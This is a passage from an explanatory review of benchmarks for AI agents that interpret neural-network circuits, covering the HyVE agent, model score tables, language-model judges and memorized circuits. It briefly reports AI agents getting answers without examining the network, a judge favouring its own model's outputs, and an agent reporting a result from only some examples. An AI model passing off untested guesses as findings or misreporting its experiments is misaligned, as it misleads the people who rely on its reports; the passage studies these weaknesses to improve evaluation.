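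Khan and colleagues tested their own agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which examines one component at a time:

1. It plans what to look at, writes code to record the component's attention or activations, and summarizes the results.
2. It proposes a role for the component.
3. It designs an intervention to test the proposal, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the proposal.
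4. If not, it tries again, up to three proposals in all.

HyVE receives the five labels only after it has examined the components. It then assigns a label to each component and describes the task.

In the `frac_prevs` network, HyVE found that the first-layer MLP's outputs for x were far from its outputs for other letters (a distance of about 2.65), while the outputs for other letters were close together (at most 0.07 apart). From this it produced the correct hypothesis that the MLP detects x. To test the hypothesis, it replaced the output for an x with the output for another letter, and this replacement had about 97% of the expected effect.

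Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The first three rows of the table show scores for the answers, and the last row shows the share of code runs that finished without an error.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
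| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A tool could score 0.64 on labels by calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, which makes the models' label scores less impressive. Qwen-3-Coder is barely better than that, and the best model is 15 points ahead. Describing components is a harder test because the tool has to name the property a component detects or the values it combines.

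Task descriptions are easier to get right because the tool can often infer the task from the examples without studying the network. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with what it finds inside the network. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same language model. Each got 77% of the task descriptions right. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. It only observed the network in 12 and did not load it at all in the other 4. An evaluator can measure how much the examples reveal by asking the same language model to name the task from the examples alone.

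### Where the agents failed

The agents' first hypotheses were usually reasonable. Khan and colleagues checked 17 components by hand and scored each hypothesis from 0 to 2 on how well it followed from the agent's observations. The three commercial models averaged 1.94, and Qwen-3-Coder averaged 1.41 because it often added details it had not observed.

Testing the ideas was harder. GPT-5.4 scored highest for the quality of its planned experiments (1.71 on a similar scale), followed by Gemini (1.41), Claude (1.24) and Qwen-3-Coder (0.71). But GPT-5.4's code failed almost half the time, so many of its good experiments produced no evidence. Common errors included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the supplied functions and not accounting for the start marker, which shifts every position by one.

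Some experiments ran but could not determine whether the hypothesis was correct. In one run, HyVE's hypothesis was that the second-layer head in `frac_prevs` computes the fraction of x's by attending mainly to the x's. The planned test was to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the network's answers got worse. They should get worse whether the head favours the x's or attends to all earlier positions equally, so the test shows only that the head matters.

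Khan and colleagues marked the description partly correct because the RASP program averages over all earlier positions equally. The trained head may not do the same, since SIIT trains its overall effect rather than its attention pattern. But a calculation supports the mark. On the input x, a, c, x, b, a head that gave each x twice the weight of other letters would return 4/6 at position 3 instead of 2/4, and another part of the network would have to correct the error. An evaluator who marks claims about attention should check the trained head as well as the program.

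When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step and kept the first hypothesis, the score for component descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini, and from 0.46 to 0.45 with GPT-5.4. Testing therefore helps a little, but untested guesses score nearly as well, so an evaluator who wants to reward evidence has to score the experiments too.

### Language models as judges

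Khan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Each judge compared a component description with the reference and scored it 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly correct) or 1 (correct). The lower of the two scores counted, which limits the effect of a lenient judge but not of a harsh one.

They compared the judges with two people using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

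$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.8. For component descriptions, Khan and colleagues use a version that counts a disagreement between "partly correct" and "correct" as smaller than one between "wrong" and "correct".

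| | Between the two people | Between people and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Quality of planned experiments | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The language models are therefore reasonable substitutes for people when given a reference description to compare with. The people disagreed so often about the planned experiments that Khan and colleagues left this measure out of the benchmark's official scores. Agreement also doesn't show that the reference describes the network correctly.

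Each judge scored its own model's task descriptions somewhat higher than the other judge did. GPT-5.4's descriptions scored 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini, while Gemini's scored 0.90 from Gemini and 0.85 from GPT-5.4. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order.

Judges can also miss differences that matter. When Schwettmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same concept. They preferred the multiple-choice test partly because it can include a case, such as a boat, on which the two descriptions differ. Their judge for this test was a fine-tuned Vicuna-13B. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time, but its training data had covered the same functions. The strong correlation (about 0.9) between its scores and people's scores for GPT-4's descriptions is better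 evidence that the judge works.

A judge can also check the evidence behind a description by running the tool's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built such a judge, MechEvalAgent, and tried it on 30 interpretability projects by people and AI agents. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. In one project, an agent used only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment.

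MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, and 51 others. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because a project failed a check if any of three runs reported a problem. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project. Still, a judge that only reads a report cannot detect wrong numbers in it.

### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of an ordinarily trained language model, Llama-3-8B. Earlier research had found a circuit that the model uses to add three numbers. The ten components include five heads that carry the numbers to the final position. Khan and colleagues also deliberately included four late components that seem important but have little effect on the answer. Three people rated the descriptions by majority vote.

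| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best component descriptions on AgenticInterpBench but did worst here. It often relied on the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the network's final vector and shows which answer it favours. A component can favour the right answer in this test without affecting the output. HyVE's standard instructions may have encouraged the mistake, since they state that every listed component matters. If Khan and colleagues kept that sentence for Llama, it was misleading for the four late components.

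The testing step can be useful because it lets HyVE revise its explanations. HyVE first proposed that one head carries the third number to the final position, but removing the head didn't reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head is a backup, and removed it together with two other heads that carry the same number. This reduced accuracy more than removing only those two, as expected if the head is a backup.

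Claude's result is encouraging, but it covers only ten components of one circuit. The correct answers also came from Khan and colleagues' experiments on the model, so they are less certain than answers built into a network. AgenticInterpBench contains no components that the tool should call unimportant. Adding some would test for the mistake that Gemini made, and the builder of a generated network would know which components were unimportant.

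### Memorized circuits

A tool that uses a language model can also get a description right because the model has memorized it. Haklay and colleagues scored their agent against published explanations of six circuits. It appeared to do well, but its language model had already memorized the indirect-object circuit and could guess some of the other explanations from superficial clues.

Their scoring method made guessing easier because GPT-5, acting as judge, had to match each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles in the same circuit. A circuit that tests whether one number is greater than another has only two roles, so random matching would be right about half the time. The indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M has seven, so random matching would be right much less often. Scores on the two circuits are therefore hard to compare without subtracting the score expected by chance.

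Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one attempt. It did about as well as the agent, which used 14 tool calls per component on average. The agent's additional experiments may have helped little, or both systems may have relied on the same knowledge. A comparison with published answers can't show which explanation is right. As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answers. It checks whether components with the same function can replace one another.

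A language model can't recall a published explanation of a freshly generated task, but if it recognizes the task, it can still assign the steps of the usual RASP program to the listed components. AgenticInterpBench has this weakness too, because its circuits come from a public collection and include standard examples such as `frac_prevs`.

A builder can estimate how much familiarity raises a tool's score by generating new programs with the same mix of primitives and depths as a public set, then comparing the tool's scores on the two. If it scores 0.83 on the public programs and 0.60 on the new ones, familiarity probably accounts for much of the difference. Shuffling the heads within each layer also helps, because a head number recalled from the public set will then be wrong.

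Another check is to change a familiar program slightly. A network might sort every list except those that begin with 7, which it reverses. A tool that recognizes sorting from a few examples and repeats the textbook program will miss the exception, and its score will be lower if the test inputs include lists that begin with 7.
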